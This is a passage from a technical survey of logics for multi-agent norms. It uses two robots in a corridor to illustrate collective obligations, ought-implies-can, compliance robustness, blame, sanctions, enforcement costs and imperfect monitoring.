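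Suppose that only the first step in the corridor matters, and that a joint action is ideal if exactly one robot goes. The pair ought to see to it that exactly one of them goes, but neither robot individually has a duty to go or to wait. Going is better for a if b waits, and waiting is better if b goes, so neither action dominates the other.

If (go, wait) is the only ideal joint action, the duty does divide between the agents. Agent a ought to go and agent b ought to wait, because no ideal joint action has a waiting or b going. A duty on all the agents divides this way whenever it amounts to a separate list of acceptable actions for each agent, as a social law does.

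This result depends on having only two grades of outcome, so that a crash and letting agent b through first both count as not ideal. With the numerical values in the discussion of Horty's logic, a crash was worse, so agent a had no duty to go.

Tamminga and Hindriks prove that the duties of two groups never contradict each other if one group contains the other or if the groups have no members in common. Duties can conflict when groups only partly overlap. In their example, a person is drowning far from the shore. Angela and Bob can save them by swimming out together, and Bob and Charlotte can do it by taking a motorized dinghy that only Charlotte can operate. Angela and Bob ought to swim, while Bob and Charlotte ought not to, and Bob cannot do his part in both. The group of all three has neither duty, since either rescue would save the person.

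To derive members' duties from a group's duty, Tamminga and Hindriks assume that the members can communicate and adopt a plan, which in the simplest case is one of the group's best joint actions. Each member then has a *member obligation* to do its part. In the corridor, if the pair adopts (go, wait), a ought to go and b ought to wait, as N2 requires at start. A plan that allowed both (go, wait) and (wait, go) would leave each robot free to do either, and they could still crash. Tamminga and Duijf, in *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, characterize the plans that coordinate a group successfully.

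Member obligations can conflict with what an agent ought to do on its own. Suppose that every joint action is ideal except the one that causes a crash. Going then risks a crash and waiting does not, so each robot on its own ought to wait. But (go, wait) is among the pair's best joint actions, and if the pair adopts it as a plan, robot a's member obligation is to go. If a designer tells each robot only to avoid any risk of a crash, both robots will wait forever, even though each is doing what it individually ought to do.

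By contrast, Blomberg and Petersson argue in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* that a shared duty does not imply that any member has a duty to contribute. They also set a stricter condition for shared duties, requiring that every member be able to see the situation from the group's perspective and to deliberate about what the group ought to do.

The check ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F b-passed does not test capacity or whether the robots have a way to agree on a plan. A specification that places a duty on a coalition should therefore also supply the plan or a procedure for choosing one.

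### Objections to the principle

Some philosophers reject even the weakest reading. E. J. Lemmon challenged it by arguing that there are moral dilemmas, in which someone both ought and ought not to do something. Robot b would face a similar conflict if an operator ordered it to enter the corridor at once while N1 required it to wait. The robot can obey either instruction, so each duty passes the ability check on its own.

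The two duties conflict with the principle only if they combine into a single duty to do both, as they do in the STIT logics above. Someone who believes in dilemmas can therefore reject the rule that combines them and still hold that ought implies can for each duty separately. For checking norms, a system that can represent conflicts is more useful than one that excludes them, because real rulebooks contain contradictions that need to be found. Broersen's separate violation markers would make this possible, since a checker could report that every choice open to b triggers at least one marker.

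Another objection concerns agents that cause their own inability. Suppose a follows N2 but b breaks it by going at start. They crash, and b can no longer get through. Under the principle, b then has no duty to get through, so it seems to have escaped that duty by breaking a rule.

The usual reply is that b had the duty until it made the duty impossible to fulfil, and violated it at that moment. Although the duty has ended, b has still violated it and may now have other duties, such as reporting the crash. A model checker can find such violations by looking for transitions from a state where b can ensure its passage to one where it cannot, provided that another action would have preserved this ability.

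The reply doesn't cover a robot that lets its battery run down and is then ordered to cross the corridor, because the robot never has the duty and the ability at the same time. The robot is at fault only if it also had a duty to remain able to carry out orders.

Jaakko Hintikka suggested a weaker principle that fits this case better: it ought to be the case that whatever ought to be is possible. Van Berkel and Lyon do not count this as a version of ought implies can, since it means only that ought should imply can. They prove an agent-specific form of it in a logic that allows contradictory duties, so someone who believes in dilemmas can consistently accept it. Their two normative readings come from the same idea.

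On such a view, inability is a defect in the situation and does not cancel a duty. If the ideal states are a-through and both-through, b can ensure its passage in both of them, so its duty passes the "normatively able" check at start under N1, even though b cannot ensure its passage at start. The result depends on which states the modeller chooses as ideal, because the check would fail if start were also ideal. Such a duty gives the designer a reason to replace N1 with N2, but it does not help b decide what to do at start.

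Tamminga and Hindriks, whose logic makes "ought implies can" a theorem, note that ethicists still disagree about whether the principle holds in every conceivable situation.

### Inability as a condition in its own right

If ought implies can, agents have no obligation to do what they are unable to do. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, introduces an operator for inability, which holds when a coalition has no joint action that guarantees φ at the next step. ATL can already express this as ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ, so the operator adds no expressive power, and Wang proves that it adds no new theorems about ability. It does provide a systematic list of laws, some of which are easy to get wrong.

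Two of the laws save work when checking duties. If a coalition is unable to ensure something, so is every smaller coalition within it. One negative result for a large coalition therefore shows that none of its subgroups has that duty either. An agent that is unable to ensure a goal is also unable to ensure any more demanding goal that includes it. Neither law works in reverse. For the first law, for instance, neither robot alone can ensure at start that a gets through at the next step, but together they can.

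An agent may have a duty to secure one of two results even though it could not have a duty to secure either one in particular. At start, for example, b cannot ensure that a has passed at the next step, and it cannot ensure that both robots are still waiting at their ends. But by waiting, b ensures that one or the other is true.

Wang also examines the coalition of all agents and the empty coalition. If all the agents together are unable to ensure φ, φ is certain to fail. If the empty coalition is unable to ensure φ, all the agents together can make it fail, which is the violability reading. Three of the ten readings can therefore be stated in terms of who can ensure φ. Actual possibility requires that all the agents together can, ability requires that the agent itself can, and violability requires that the empty coalition cannot.

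A coalition may also be unable to ensure either φ or its opposite. At start, robot a cannot ensure that somebody gets through at the next step, and it cannot ensure that nobody does. The same is true of robot b, although the two together can ensure either result. Each robot's position is the reverse of the control reading, so a duty on either robot alone would fail the ability check, whichever result it required.

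The logic covers only a single step, so it cannot represent how an agent becomes unable, as the robot with the flat battery did. It also does not distinguish an agent that has no suitable action from one that has such an action but does not know it.

Wang proposes AI safety as one application, where a requirement might be that a system is unable to guarantee some harm. Wang warns that this is not a complete safety guarantee. In the corridor example, neither robot alone is able to guarantee a crash at start, because the other may wait, but they can still crash at the next step. To rule that out, a checker has to establish that the two robots together are unable to bring about a crash.

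## Which agents must comply, and who is to blame

N2's guarantees in the corridor depend on both robots following it. If b breaks it by going at start, the robots may crash even if a obeys. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (2009), expect some agents in any large system to break the rules. An agent may fail to receive a message, may benefit from breaking the rule, or may be malicious, like a computer virus. Incentives and penalties help with only some of these agents, so the paper examines how effective a norm remains when some agents ignore it.

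### Necessary and sufficient coalitions

A coalition is *sufficient* for a norm and an objective if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whether or not anyone else does. It is *necessary* if the objective fails whenever one of its members does not comply. To test a given set of compliant agents, the checker deletes only the actions that the norm forbids to those agents. Ågotnes and colleagues define this for models in which agents take turns, but the definitions carry over to the corridor. N2 tells b to wait at start and a to go, and there are four possible sets of compliant robots:

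| Who follows N2 | No crash can occur | b can guarantee its passage | a can avoid a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | false | false | true |
| only a | false | true | false |
| only b | true | false | true |
| both | true | true | true |

Robot b's compliance is necessary and sufficient to rule out a crash, while a's compliance is necessary and sufficient for b to be able to get through. The same norm therefore has a different critical agent for each objective. An engineer who has time to test only one robot's software thoroughly should choose b's to prevent crashes, or a's to prevent b from getting stuck.

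The last column shows that compliance can do harm. If nobody follows N2, a can stay safe by waiting, but if only a follows it, a has to go at start and may run into b. The empty coalition is therefore not sufficient, even though the objective holds when nobody complies, because adding a makes the objective fail. b belongs to every sufficient coalition, but its compliance is not necessary.

This cannot happen with objectives that only require something of every path, such as the absence of crashes, because each further compliant agent only removes paths. For these objectives, checking sufficiency takes polynomial time. The program deletes the actions forbidden to the coalition and runs the model checker once. Checking whether an agent is necessary is just as easy. The program lets everyone except that agent comply and tests whether the objective fails.

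For general objectives, Ågotnes and colleagues prove that both problems are co-NP-complete. A single set of compliant agents that fails to achieve the objective refutes a claim of sufficiency, but confirming the claim may require checking every possible set. With twenty agents outside the coalition, there are more than a million sets.

A designer may also know which agents are reliable and want a norm that works as long as those agents comply. Deciding whether such a norm exists is in NP, so it is no harder than ordinary feasibility. The norm has to work even when only the reliable agents comply, so the designer can drop its bans on everyone else. A program then only has to guess bans for the reliable agents and check the result once. Ågotnes and colleagues instead state that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which would make it harder than ordinary feasibility unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same class,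 and most researchers believe they are different.

### How many violators a norm can survive

Sometimes only the number of violators matters. Ågotnes and colleagues define a norm's *resilience* as the largest number k such that the objective is still met no matter which k agents violate the norm. In one of their examples, four people share three computers, and the norm requires anyone who has a computer to give it up at their next turn. Two violators can keep two computers forever, but the other two people can still take turns with the third. Three violators can keep all three computers, so the resilience is two. Computing resilience is again co-NP-complete in general.

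In the corridor, N2 has a resilience of zero with respect to crashes, because a single violation by b can cause a crash. A violation by a is harmless, but the resilience value does not reflect this.

Norms with few bans tend to be fragile. If every ban is needed, the compliance of every agent the norm restricts is necessary, since a violator in effect removes its own bans. In Shi and Naumov's river example, one factory violating the three-ban law can lead to all three dumping their waste on the same day. The six-ban law still works if any one factory violates it, because the other two never dump on the same day.

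### A logic of compliance

Many claims about robustness involve neither a fixed coalition nor a number. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a plant that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. To express such claims, they introduce Norm Compliance CTL, which adds two operators to the temporal logic CTL:

- ⟨P⟩φ means that some coalition with property P makes φ true by complying;
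- [P]φ means that every coalition with property P does.

The property can require that a coalition include certain agents, lie within a given set or have at least a certain number of members, and "not", "and" and "or" can combine such conditions. For the plant, P would be "includes a sensor, and includes a valve or the shutdown". The formula [P]φ ∧ [¬P]¬φ then means that the coalitions with property P are exactly those whose compliance achieves φ. For crashes in the corridor, this becomes

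[includes b]⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬crash ∧ [excludes b]¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬crash.

Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes (*NORMC*, 2012) built a model checker for this logic and tried it on the main example from the robustness paper. Four researchers at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three computers. Each needs certain equipment, and anyone who holds everything they need must release it at their next turn. Ågotnes and colleagues had claimed that if researchers a, b and c complied, everyone would get what they needed again and again. The checker showed that this was false on a model with 62,500 states and 470,596 transitions.

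It produced a loop in which all four comply, yet a, b and c never hold everything they need. Researcher b, for example, keeps swapping the printer for a scanner and back. Because the norm was too weak, Kaźmierczak and colleagues added a rule that nobody may release anything until they have everything they need. With this rule, compliance by a, b and c is sufficient, and compliance by any coalition that leaves out one of them is not sufficient.

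Norm Compliance CTL formulas have no way to end a coalition's compliance once it has started, so they cannot express that C complies for three steps and then D takes over. They also cannot express that b can guarantee its passage, because CTL has no strategies.

### Strategies under assumptions about compliance

Knobbout and Dastani (2012), in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, extend ATL instead. Their basic formula makes two assumptions about compliance, one for the coalition and one for everyone else. It means that the coalition has a strategy that complies in the first way and ensures its goal as long as the others comply in the second way. For N2 and the goal that b gets through, the results at start are:

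| | a obeys | a always disobeys | a may do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| b may do anything | true | true | false |
| b obeys | true | false | false |

If a obeys, b can wait and then follow. If a can be relied on to disobey, a will wait at start, so b can go first, although this breaks b's own ban. b cannot guarantee its passage because it does not know whether a will obey. Knobbout and Dastani find the same pattern in their own example of two trains at the ends of a single-track tunnel.

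Knobbout and Dastani also allow norms that apply to a group. In the tunnel, one norm forbids the pair of trains to enter together, and another forbids the second train to wait. Both trains can obey every norm addressed to them individually and still crash. They therefore distinguish seven kinds of compliance. Three are forms of obedience: the agents follow all norms addressed to them individually or as a group, each follows its individual norms, or at least one does. Three are the corresponding forms of disobedience, and the seventh allows any behavior.

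Deleting forbidden actions no longer works, because it could leave agents with no action. For example, no joint action in the tunnel breaks both norms, so if the model kept only actions that break both, the trains would have no way to continue. Knobbout and Dastani instead redirect transitions. If the coalition breaks its own assumption, the transition leads to a state where it has lost. If only the others break theirs, the transition leads to a state where the coalition has won. The standard ATL algorithm then gives the answer in time polynomial in the size of the model, the set of norms and the formula.

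In this framework, a step counts as a violation if a forbidden action could have produced it, even if the agent did something else. This is like an observer who sees the result but not the choices. One agent can then force another into a violation by choosing an action that leads to the same state whatever the other does. Knobbout and Dastani define three grades of protection:

- Nobody can force others into a violation.
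- Every coalition always has a strategy that avoids one.
- Avoiding the forbidden actions is always enough.

In the corridor, each joint action at start leads to a different state, so N2 meets even the third condition.

### Blame for a broken joint obligation

After a failure, one can ask either who broke the rules or who could have prevented it. Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, take the first approach, for two agents that act at the same time. They treat a set of norms as a contract, and an action succeeds only if both agents attempt it, as when two robots lift a package together. Every norm has one agent p as its main subject:

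| Norm | Broken if | Agent to blame |
|---|---|---|
| p must do x | either agent fails to attempt x | p if it did not attempt x, otherwise the other |
| p must not do x | both attempt x | p |
| p may do x | p attempts x and the other does not | the other |

To apply this to N2, we can treat "a passes first" as a joint action, which a attempts by going and b by waiting, and oblige both robots to do it at start. If they crash, a attempted the action and b did not, so only b is to blame under this method. If both wait, a is to blame. If a waits and b goes, both are to blame.

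If the contract obliged only a, then under this method b would not be to blame in the last case. Kharraz and colleagues reason that if the main subject has not tried, the other agent no longer has to cooperate.

A contract can also give agents a second chance. In the package example, the robots may try again if the first lift fails. If robot 1 refuses twice while robot 0 tries twice, the method blames robot 1. If robot 0 gives up on the second attempt, the method blames robot 0, even though robot 1 caused the first failure. A separate score counts each robot's violations, including those the second attempt repairs. When two norms contradict each other, so that nobody could have satisfied both, the method blames neither agent.

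To check this automatically, a tool translates the contract into an automaton with separate failure states for violations by the first agent, the second, both or neither. It runs the automaton alongside models of the two agents' programs and tests which failure states the combined system can reach. An engineer can then find out before deployment whether b's program could put b at fault. The automaton's size is linear in the length of the contract, but can be exponential if the contract uses regular expressions to describe when norms apply.

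### Responsibility as the power to prevent

Strategic accounts define blame without reference to norms. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) defines a coalition as blameworthy for something that is true if the coalition had a strategy to prevent it. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) also requires that the coalition have no unnecessary members, and counts only strategies that the agents could have carried out with the information they had.

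The test uses ATL. The program searches back through the states that led to the outcome φ for one where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G ¬φ was true for the group C but not for any smaller group within it. Because of the restriction on information, this problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, which places it above NP. When every agent can see the current state, the ordinary ATL algorithm is enough.

After a crash in the corridor, each robot counts as responsible, since either could have prevented the crash by waiting. Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that measures how much each agent adds to the groups it could join, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join. Here each robot gets one half. The two approaches compare as follows:

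| Situation | Contract method | Strategic account |
|---|---|---|
| Crash under N2 | b | a and b, half each |
| Crash under N2, with a unable to wait at start | b | b |
| Crash with no norm in force | nobody | a and b, half each |

Under N2, both approaches put b at fault, but they differ about a, which only did what the norm required. Blaming a for this seems wrong. Knobbout and Dastani's logic could be used to combine the two approaches by counting an agent as responsible only if it had an *obedient* strategy that would have prevented the outcome. Under N2, only b had such a strategy. But under N1, which leaves a free to wait, a would again share responsibility, even though it broke no rule.

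The strategic account can also hold a group responsible when no member could have prevented the outcome alone. Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss a traveller with two enemies. The first poisons the traveller's water, the second later empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. Neither enemy could have prevented the death alone, but together they could have, so each is half responsible. A causal account by Chockler and Halpern instead assigns all causal responsibility to the second enemy, because the empty canteen killed the traveller.

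Under the standard definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it had a strategy that was certain to prevent it. This causes problems when outcomes depend on chance. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical adviser that can choose between treatments with a 55, 30 or 10 per cent risk of death. If it chooses the riskiest and the patient dies, it is not responsible under this definition, because no treatment was certain to prevent death.

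The definition can also be too harsh. Under it, a self-driving car that has an accident at normal speed is responsible because it could have stopped in a car park. Gladyshev and colleagues define responsibility for failing to minimise a risk and, separately, for increasing it. The first definition covers the adviser's choice, and the car is not responsible under the second. Both apply even if no harm occurs, and a program can check them in polynomial time. Which definition to use depends on the application, since a duty to minimise risk would require the car to stay in the car park.

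All these methods take the agents' compliance or behaviour as given rather than predicting it. A norm with a resilience of two still works if any two agents violate it, but more than two might. If all the robots in a warehouse run the same software, a single bug could make them all break the norm at once.

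## Sanctions, incentives and the cost of enforcement

N1 prevents crashes only if b obeys it, and whenever a hesitates, b can get through sooner by disobeying. Grossi and colleagues use the term "norm implementation problem" for the question of how a designer can get agents to comply. If the designer cannot make the forbidden action impossible, the answer depends on what the agents want and what they would lose by violating the norm.

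### Norms as mechanisms

In economics, mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players bring about a result the designer wants. In *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, Bulling and Dastani apply this idea to concurrent game structures. Their norm sets contain two kinds of rule. A counts-as rule marks states as violations, such as any state in which a driver has parked without paying. A sanction rule attaches a consequence to a violation, such as a fine of 50 euros.

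Each agent has a preference list, which pairs temporal conditions with numbers. The agent's payoff from a path is the number next to the first condition on the list that the path satisfies. Robot b's list could be:

1. b gets through before a: 10
2. b gets through: 6
3. there is never a crash: 2
4. anything else: 0

With this list, b receives 2 if it waits forever and 0 if it crashes.

The designer also writes the desired behaviour as a temporal condition, which may vary with the agents' preferences. A norm set *implements* this behaviour in Nash equilibrium if, for every combination of preferences considered, every equilibrium of the game under those norms produces a path that satisfies the condition. Bulling and Dastani also allow other standards of rational behaviour, such as dominant strategies, which are best for an agent whatever the others do.

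The designer therefore does not need to know exactly what the agents want, but the norm set has to work even for the agent with the most to gain from a violation. The definition also has a loophole when a game has no equilibrium. Suppose two agents each pick one of two moves, and one wants the moves to match while the other wants them to differ. Whichever moves they pick, one of them would do better by switching, so no equilibrium exists unless they can randomise. Every norm set that leaves this game unchanged then implements every behaviour, because there is no equilibrium to serve as a counterexample. A designer should check that an equilibrium exists before relying on a positive answer.

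Checking whether a given norm set implements a behaviour in Nash equilibrium is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Refuting the claim requires finding a combination of strategies that leads to unwanted behaviour and confirming that no agent could do better by deviating. Deciding whether any suitable norm set exists is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, since it adds a search through norm sets. Both classes contain NP and are probably larger. Bulling and Dastani (2016), in *Norm-based mechanism design*, give the same two complexity results and add an executable language for specifying environments governed by norms.

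Oddly, the definitions in the earlier paper can make a fined action impossible. In the paper's main example, two agents each show heads or tails, and with one set of preferences both want a mismatch, which leads to a state the designer wants to avoid. The norm set marks this state as a violation, and the sanction changes one of the facts true there. An action stays available only if the state it leads to is still in the model, and the sanction has replaced the original state, so both mismatches become impossible, which is regimentation. Taken literally, the definitions would also mean that the parking fine makes it impossible to park without paying, unless the description of the action already included the fine.

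Galimullin and colleagues model sanctions that leave violations possible. A forbidden joint action leads to a copy of the usual next state with the label "fine" added, and the agents can continue from there. In the corridor, if b went at start, the result would be a fined copy of crash or b-through. The fine gives b a reason to wait if b's preference list mentions it, and otherwise has no effect on b.

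Bulling and Dastani also point out that their norm sets are very powerful, because a sanction can change any fact that matters to an agent. They suggest limiting which facts a sanction can change. In the corridor, an enforcer can plausibly change whether b owes money but not whether b has crashed.

### The smallest fine that works

Suppose that a's preferences mirror b's, that each robot either always goes at start or always waits there, and that once one robot has passed, the other follows. Without a fine, b's payoffs are:

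| | b goes at start | b waits at start |
|---|---|---|
| a goes at start | 0 (crash) | 6 (b passes second) |
| a waits at start | 10 (b passes first) | 2 (nobody ever passes) |

If a goes, b does better by waiting even without a fine. If a waits, b gets 10 by going and 2 by waiting. The smallest fine for going that makes waiting a best response to both of a's strategies is therefore 10 − 2 = 8.

With a fine of exactly 8, b is indifferent between going and waiting when a waits, so "a waits and b goes" is still an equilibrium. Any larger fine leaves only the equilibrium in which a goes and b waits. In Bulling and Dastani's terms, a fine of 9 implements N1 in Nash equilibrium and a fine of 8 does not. A fine of 9 would also keep b waiting forever if a had broken down.

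The fine needed to deter b from going first depends on what b expects a to do. If a waits for one step and then goes, b gets 6 by being patient, so going first gains it only 4, assuming that delay doesn't reduce its payoff. If b can rely on a to go at once, as N2 requires, b needs no fine. Robot a needs none either, because going is its best response to b's waiting. N2 is then self-enforcing, because neither robot gains by breaking it at start as long as the other obeys. But the mirror-image rule is self-enforcing too, so the robots still need to know which rule is in force.

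Now suppose that an enforcer detects a violation only with probability p. The expected fine is pF, and b has a reason to wait even when a waits only if

pF > 8, or F > 8/p.

If the enforcer detects one violation in four, the fine must exceed 32. If b's owner can pay no more than 20, the enforcer must detect more than 40 per cent of violations. The designer also has to know how much b could gain, because if the gain might be as high as 40, the fine must exceed 40/p. The formula assumes that b weighs gains and losses by their expected value. A robot that maximises expected reward does this by design, but a person may not.

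### What holds in equilibrium

Rational verification is the problem of checking what happens if agents pursue their own goals. Perelli (2019), in *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguishes two versions: E-Nash, which is checking whether a temporal condition holds in some Nash equilibrium, and A-Nash, which is checking whether it holds in all of them. In the corridor, "a passes first" holds in only some equilibria without a fine, but in all of them with a fine above 8.

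Perelli gives the example of two agents that share files through a server. Each wants to download the other's files again and again, and the designer wants to prevent simultaneous downloads, which would overload the system. This condition holds in an equilibrium where the agents take turns uploading, but not in another where both upload all the time. A norm that forbids each agent in turn from uploading makes the condition true in every equilibrium.

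However, the norm does not ensure that anyone shares files. If neither agent ever uploads, neither can get the other's files by changing only its own behaviour, so never uploading is also an equilibrium. This equilibrium satisfies the designer's condition because a system without downloads cannot overload. The designer would also have to require that downloads keep happening.

Norms can also create equilibria where there were none. If the designer may disable any action at any time, a norm can leave each agent only one action at every step, which produces an equilibrium because no agent can deviate. In this setting, finding a norm is PSPACE-complete for both E-Nash and A-Nash. If the designer can disable only certain actions, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for E-Nash, and Perelli's procedure for A-Nash takes at most triply exponential time. These bounds are much higher than Bulling and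 Dastani's, partly because Perelli's agents can remember the past, whereas Bulling and Dastani allow only memoryless strategies.

### Assuming the worst or assuming self-interest

ATL ignores the agents' preferences, so a coalition's strategy has to succeed even when the other agents act in ways that harm themselves. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) illustrates why this can be too strict. If all the drivers in the world might conspire to kill a car's passenger, the safest strategy is to leave the car locked in a garage.

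The corridor has a milder version of this problem. Under N1, b cannot guarantee its passage in the ATL sense, because a might wait forever. But the payoffs above reward a for getting through, and a gains nothing by waiting once a fine has deterred b. Both robots pass in the only remaining equilibrium. A designer who trusts these payoffs can use N1 without adding N2's requirement that a go.

Assuming equilibrium understates the risk of crashes. Without a fine, both equilibria of the corridor are crash-free, so "no crash" passes the A-Nash test even if no norm is in force. But the robots can crash if each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers. A fine above 8 removes this problem for b, because waiting is then better for b whatever a does.

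A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one agent changing its strategy alone, so two agents might still benefit from breaking a norm together. Bulling and Dastani leave robustness against such groups to future work, along with cases where only some agents are rational.

The worst-case assumption suits claims that something dangerous cannot happen, especially when the designer does not know who built the other agents. Alechina and colleagues make no assumptions about agents' goals because the designer of an open system often does not know them. The equilibrium assumption is better suited to claims about progress, such as "everyone eventually gets through", when the designer has good evidence about what the agents want and a mistake would cause only delay.

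A specification can use both. In the corridor example, a model checker can confirm that no crash is possible as long as b follows N1, whatever a does. Equilibrium analysis can then show that both robots will get through. The first result still depends on b's compliance, so if the designer relies on a fine to make b comply, the safety claim also depends on b's payoffs and on the enforcer.

### The price of enforcement

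Deterring b is worthwhile only if it costs less than the crashes it prevents. The methods for synthesizing norms discussed so far mostly leave out such costs. Alechina, Logan and Perelli (2025), in *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*, assign a cost to every set of bans a norm might impose at one step. The cost can represent what enforcement requires of the operator, since controlling access may be harder at an open-air concert than at a metro station. It can also represent what the agents lose, which is nothing for non-smokers under a smoking ban.

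A norm's cost can be measured by its most expensive step or by its average over an infinite run. A short lockdown during a pandemic may have a high cost by the first measure and a low one by the second. In one example, two vehicles meet at a crossing, and stopping an ambulance costs 100 while stopping the other vehicle costs 1. If robot a were the ambulance, N1 would never cost more than 1 per step. The norm under which the robots take turns would cost 100 at every second step as long as both remained at start.

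Synthesis without costs uses an extra player that chooses the bans. To limit the cost of each step, Alechina, Logan and Perelli allow this player to choose only sets of bans whose cost is within a given bound. This leaves the complexity of synthesis unchanged. If adding bans never lowers the cost, binary search can find the lowest workable bound, taking about ten rounds for a maximum cost of 1,000. The objective can be any formula of an extension of ATL* that can also express the existence of a Nash equilibrium.

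Minimising the average cost is harder, because there may be no norm that achieves the minimum. Suppose an enforcer must keep a lane usable by repeatedly stopping all traffic to clear it, and each stop costs 1. Clearing the lane every 10 steps costs 0.1 per step, and clearing it every 1,000 steps costs 0.001. A norm with more memory can always leave a longer gap between stops, but no norm with finite memory can reduce the average cost to zero. If the objective is that a given coalition can ensure some temporal condition, there is always a norm whose average cost is as close to the lower limit as the designer likes. All these norms are regimented, and Alechina, Logan and Perelli leave sanctions to future work.

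Perelli distinguishes costs that the designer pays once, when first using a ban, from costs that recur each time the ban applies. A barrier is mostly a one-time cost, while a guard's wages recur.

A designer can also use fewer bans by accepting that harm may occur, provided that somebody is always responsible for it. Shi and Naumov call such a law "gap-free". In their river example, preventing the fish from dying takes three bans, but a gap-free law needs only one. If the first factory may not dump on day one, either of the others can save the fish by dumping on that day. So if the fish die on day one, the first factory broke the law, and if they die on another day, the other two failed to use a safe option. Someone can therefore always be fined, but Shi and Naumov leave incentives out of their model, so it doesn't show whether the fine would deter them.

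### Enforcers with a budget

An enforcer may also intervene while the system is running. In obstruction logics, an enforcer called the demon faces a traveller who moves through a graph. Before each move, the demon can disable some connections whose total cost is within a budget. These connections return after the move. The formulas describe what the demon can ensure whatever route the traveller takes.

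*On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) introduces a logic in which the enforcer, called the demon, removes connections permanently and can therefore spread the work over several moves. Suppose an attacker is one move away from a server that has two connections to a secret file and one to a harmless page. Blocking a connection costs 1, and the demon has a budget of 1 per move. If blocks are temporary, the demon can close only one of the two dangerous connections when the attacker reaches the server, so the attacker can use the other. If blocks are permanent, the demon can close one dangerous connection beforehand and the other when the attacker arrives.

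In a second logic, an "angel" adds connections instead. In an example from Catta and colleagues, a user gets stuck in an error state after typing a wrong password. By adding a connection at a cost of 1, the angel can ensure that the user can always leave the error state, but not that the user does leave. A third logic lets the angel and demon act at the same time, either together or against each other. Model checking is PSPACE-complete for the first two logics and takes at most exponential space for the third.

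These logics have only one traveller, so in the corridor it would have to represent both robots. Removing the connection from start to crash would prevent the robots from going at the same time but, unlike N1, would not determine which one has to wait.

### Buying compliance

A designer can also pay agents to accept restrictions, but may not know how much each restriction costs them. Bulling and Dastani assume that the agents' preferences are public. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, by Wu, Huang and Wang, treats these costs as private information and uses an auction to find them out.

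The designer assigns values to ATL formulas and receives the value of each formula that is true once the law is in force. The profit is the total value minus the payments to the agents. Suppose that ruling out crashes is worth 10 to the designer, and that a ban costs robot a 5 and robot b 3. N1 needs one ban on b and its mirror image needs one on a, so N1 is cheaper. But if the designer pays whatever cost the chosen robot reports, b can claim a cost of 4.9 and still be chosen.

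A simple auction removes the incentive to exaggerate costs. The designer bans the robot that reports the lower cost and pays it the amount the other robot reported. Robot b then receives 5 whether it reports 3 or 4.9. The designer's profit falls from 7 to 5 because the designer doesn't know b's cost.

The auction designed by Wu, Huang and Wang handles laws that take several actions from each agent. It maximises the designer's expected profit using the probabilities of different costs, which everyone is assumed to know. Honest reporting is in each agent's interest, and no agent expects to lose by taking part. Choosing the law is FPᴺᴾ-complete, which roughly means that a program could do it with a moderate number of calls to a solver for NP problems. The paper translates the task into integer linear programming, for which industrial solvers exist.

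The auction assumes that every ban costs an agent the same amount, which is a strong simplification, since a ban on going may cost b much more than a ban on waiting. The model also deletes the actions that the designer has paid to ban, so it does not cover a robot that takes the money and goes anyway. The designer would still have to detect this.

### What a monitor can see

In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan call a monitor imperfect for a norm if it cannot observe enough to detect violations. Suppose a camera at the corridor shows only whether both robots have got through. The footage is the same whether robot b waited its turn or went first, so a fine based on it would apply in both cases or in neither.

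A monitor that registers only crashes catches b if both robots go. But b has an incentive to go when a waits, which causes no crash, so "a waits and b goes" remains an equilibrium however large the fine. N1 is effective, but this monitor cannot enforce it on a robot that knows that a will wait.

The fine can still deter b if b is unsure what a will do. Suppose that a always goes at start with probability 0.1 and otherwise always waits. Going then gives b an expected payoff of 9 − 0.1F, and waiting gives it 2.4, so b does better by waiting if the fine F exceeds 66. If the monitor detected every violation, a fine of just over 6.6 would be enough with the same uncertainty about a.

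A monitor may also report violations that did not happen. If it fines b with probability p when b goes and with probability q when b waits, the fine deters b from going when a waits only if

(p − q)F > 8.

If b is fined with probability p = 0.25 when it disobeys and q = 0.05 when it obeys, the fine F must exceed 40, compared with 32 when q = 0. If p and q are equal, no fine can deter b, because b is fined just as often when it obeys.

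Enforcers have incentives too. Suppose a always waits and the fine is more than 8, but each check on b costs the enforcer 1. If b never breaks the rule, the enforcer does better by not checking, which gives b a reason to break it. If catching a violation is worth 20 to the enforcer, the two reach an equilibrium when b breaks the rule one time in twenty, because the average gain from a check then equals its cost. Reducing the cost of a check lowers this rate, but not to zero. The designer can avoid this problem by programming the monitor to keep checking at a fixed rate high enough to deter b, even if it never catches a violation.

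## Norms for agents that cannot see the whole situation

A robot that sees too little may be unable to follow a norm, just as N1 cannot be enforced with a camera that shows too little. So far, both robots could always tell which state they were in. Suppose instead that b's sensors register whether b has passed and whether there has been a crash, but not whether a is still waiting at the far end. Then b cannot distinguish start, where N2 requires it to wait, from a-through, where it may go.

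To represent agents' limited view of the situation, the model needs an extra relation for each agent, which links the states that look the same to that agent. Linked states must offer the agent the same actions, or it could tell them apart by its options. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, point out that an agent can carry out a strategy only if it prescribes the same action in states that look the same to the agent. Such strategies are called *uniform*.

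### The corridor with and without memory

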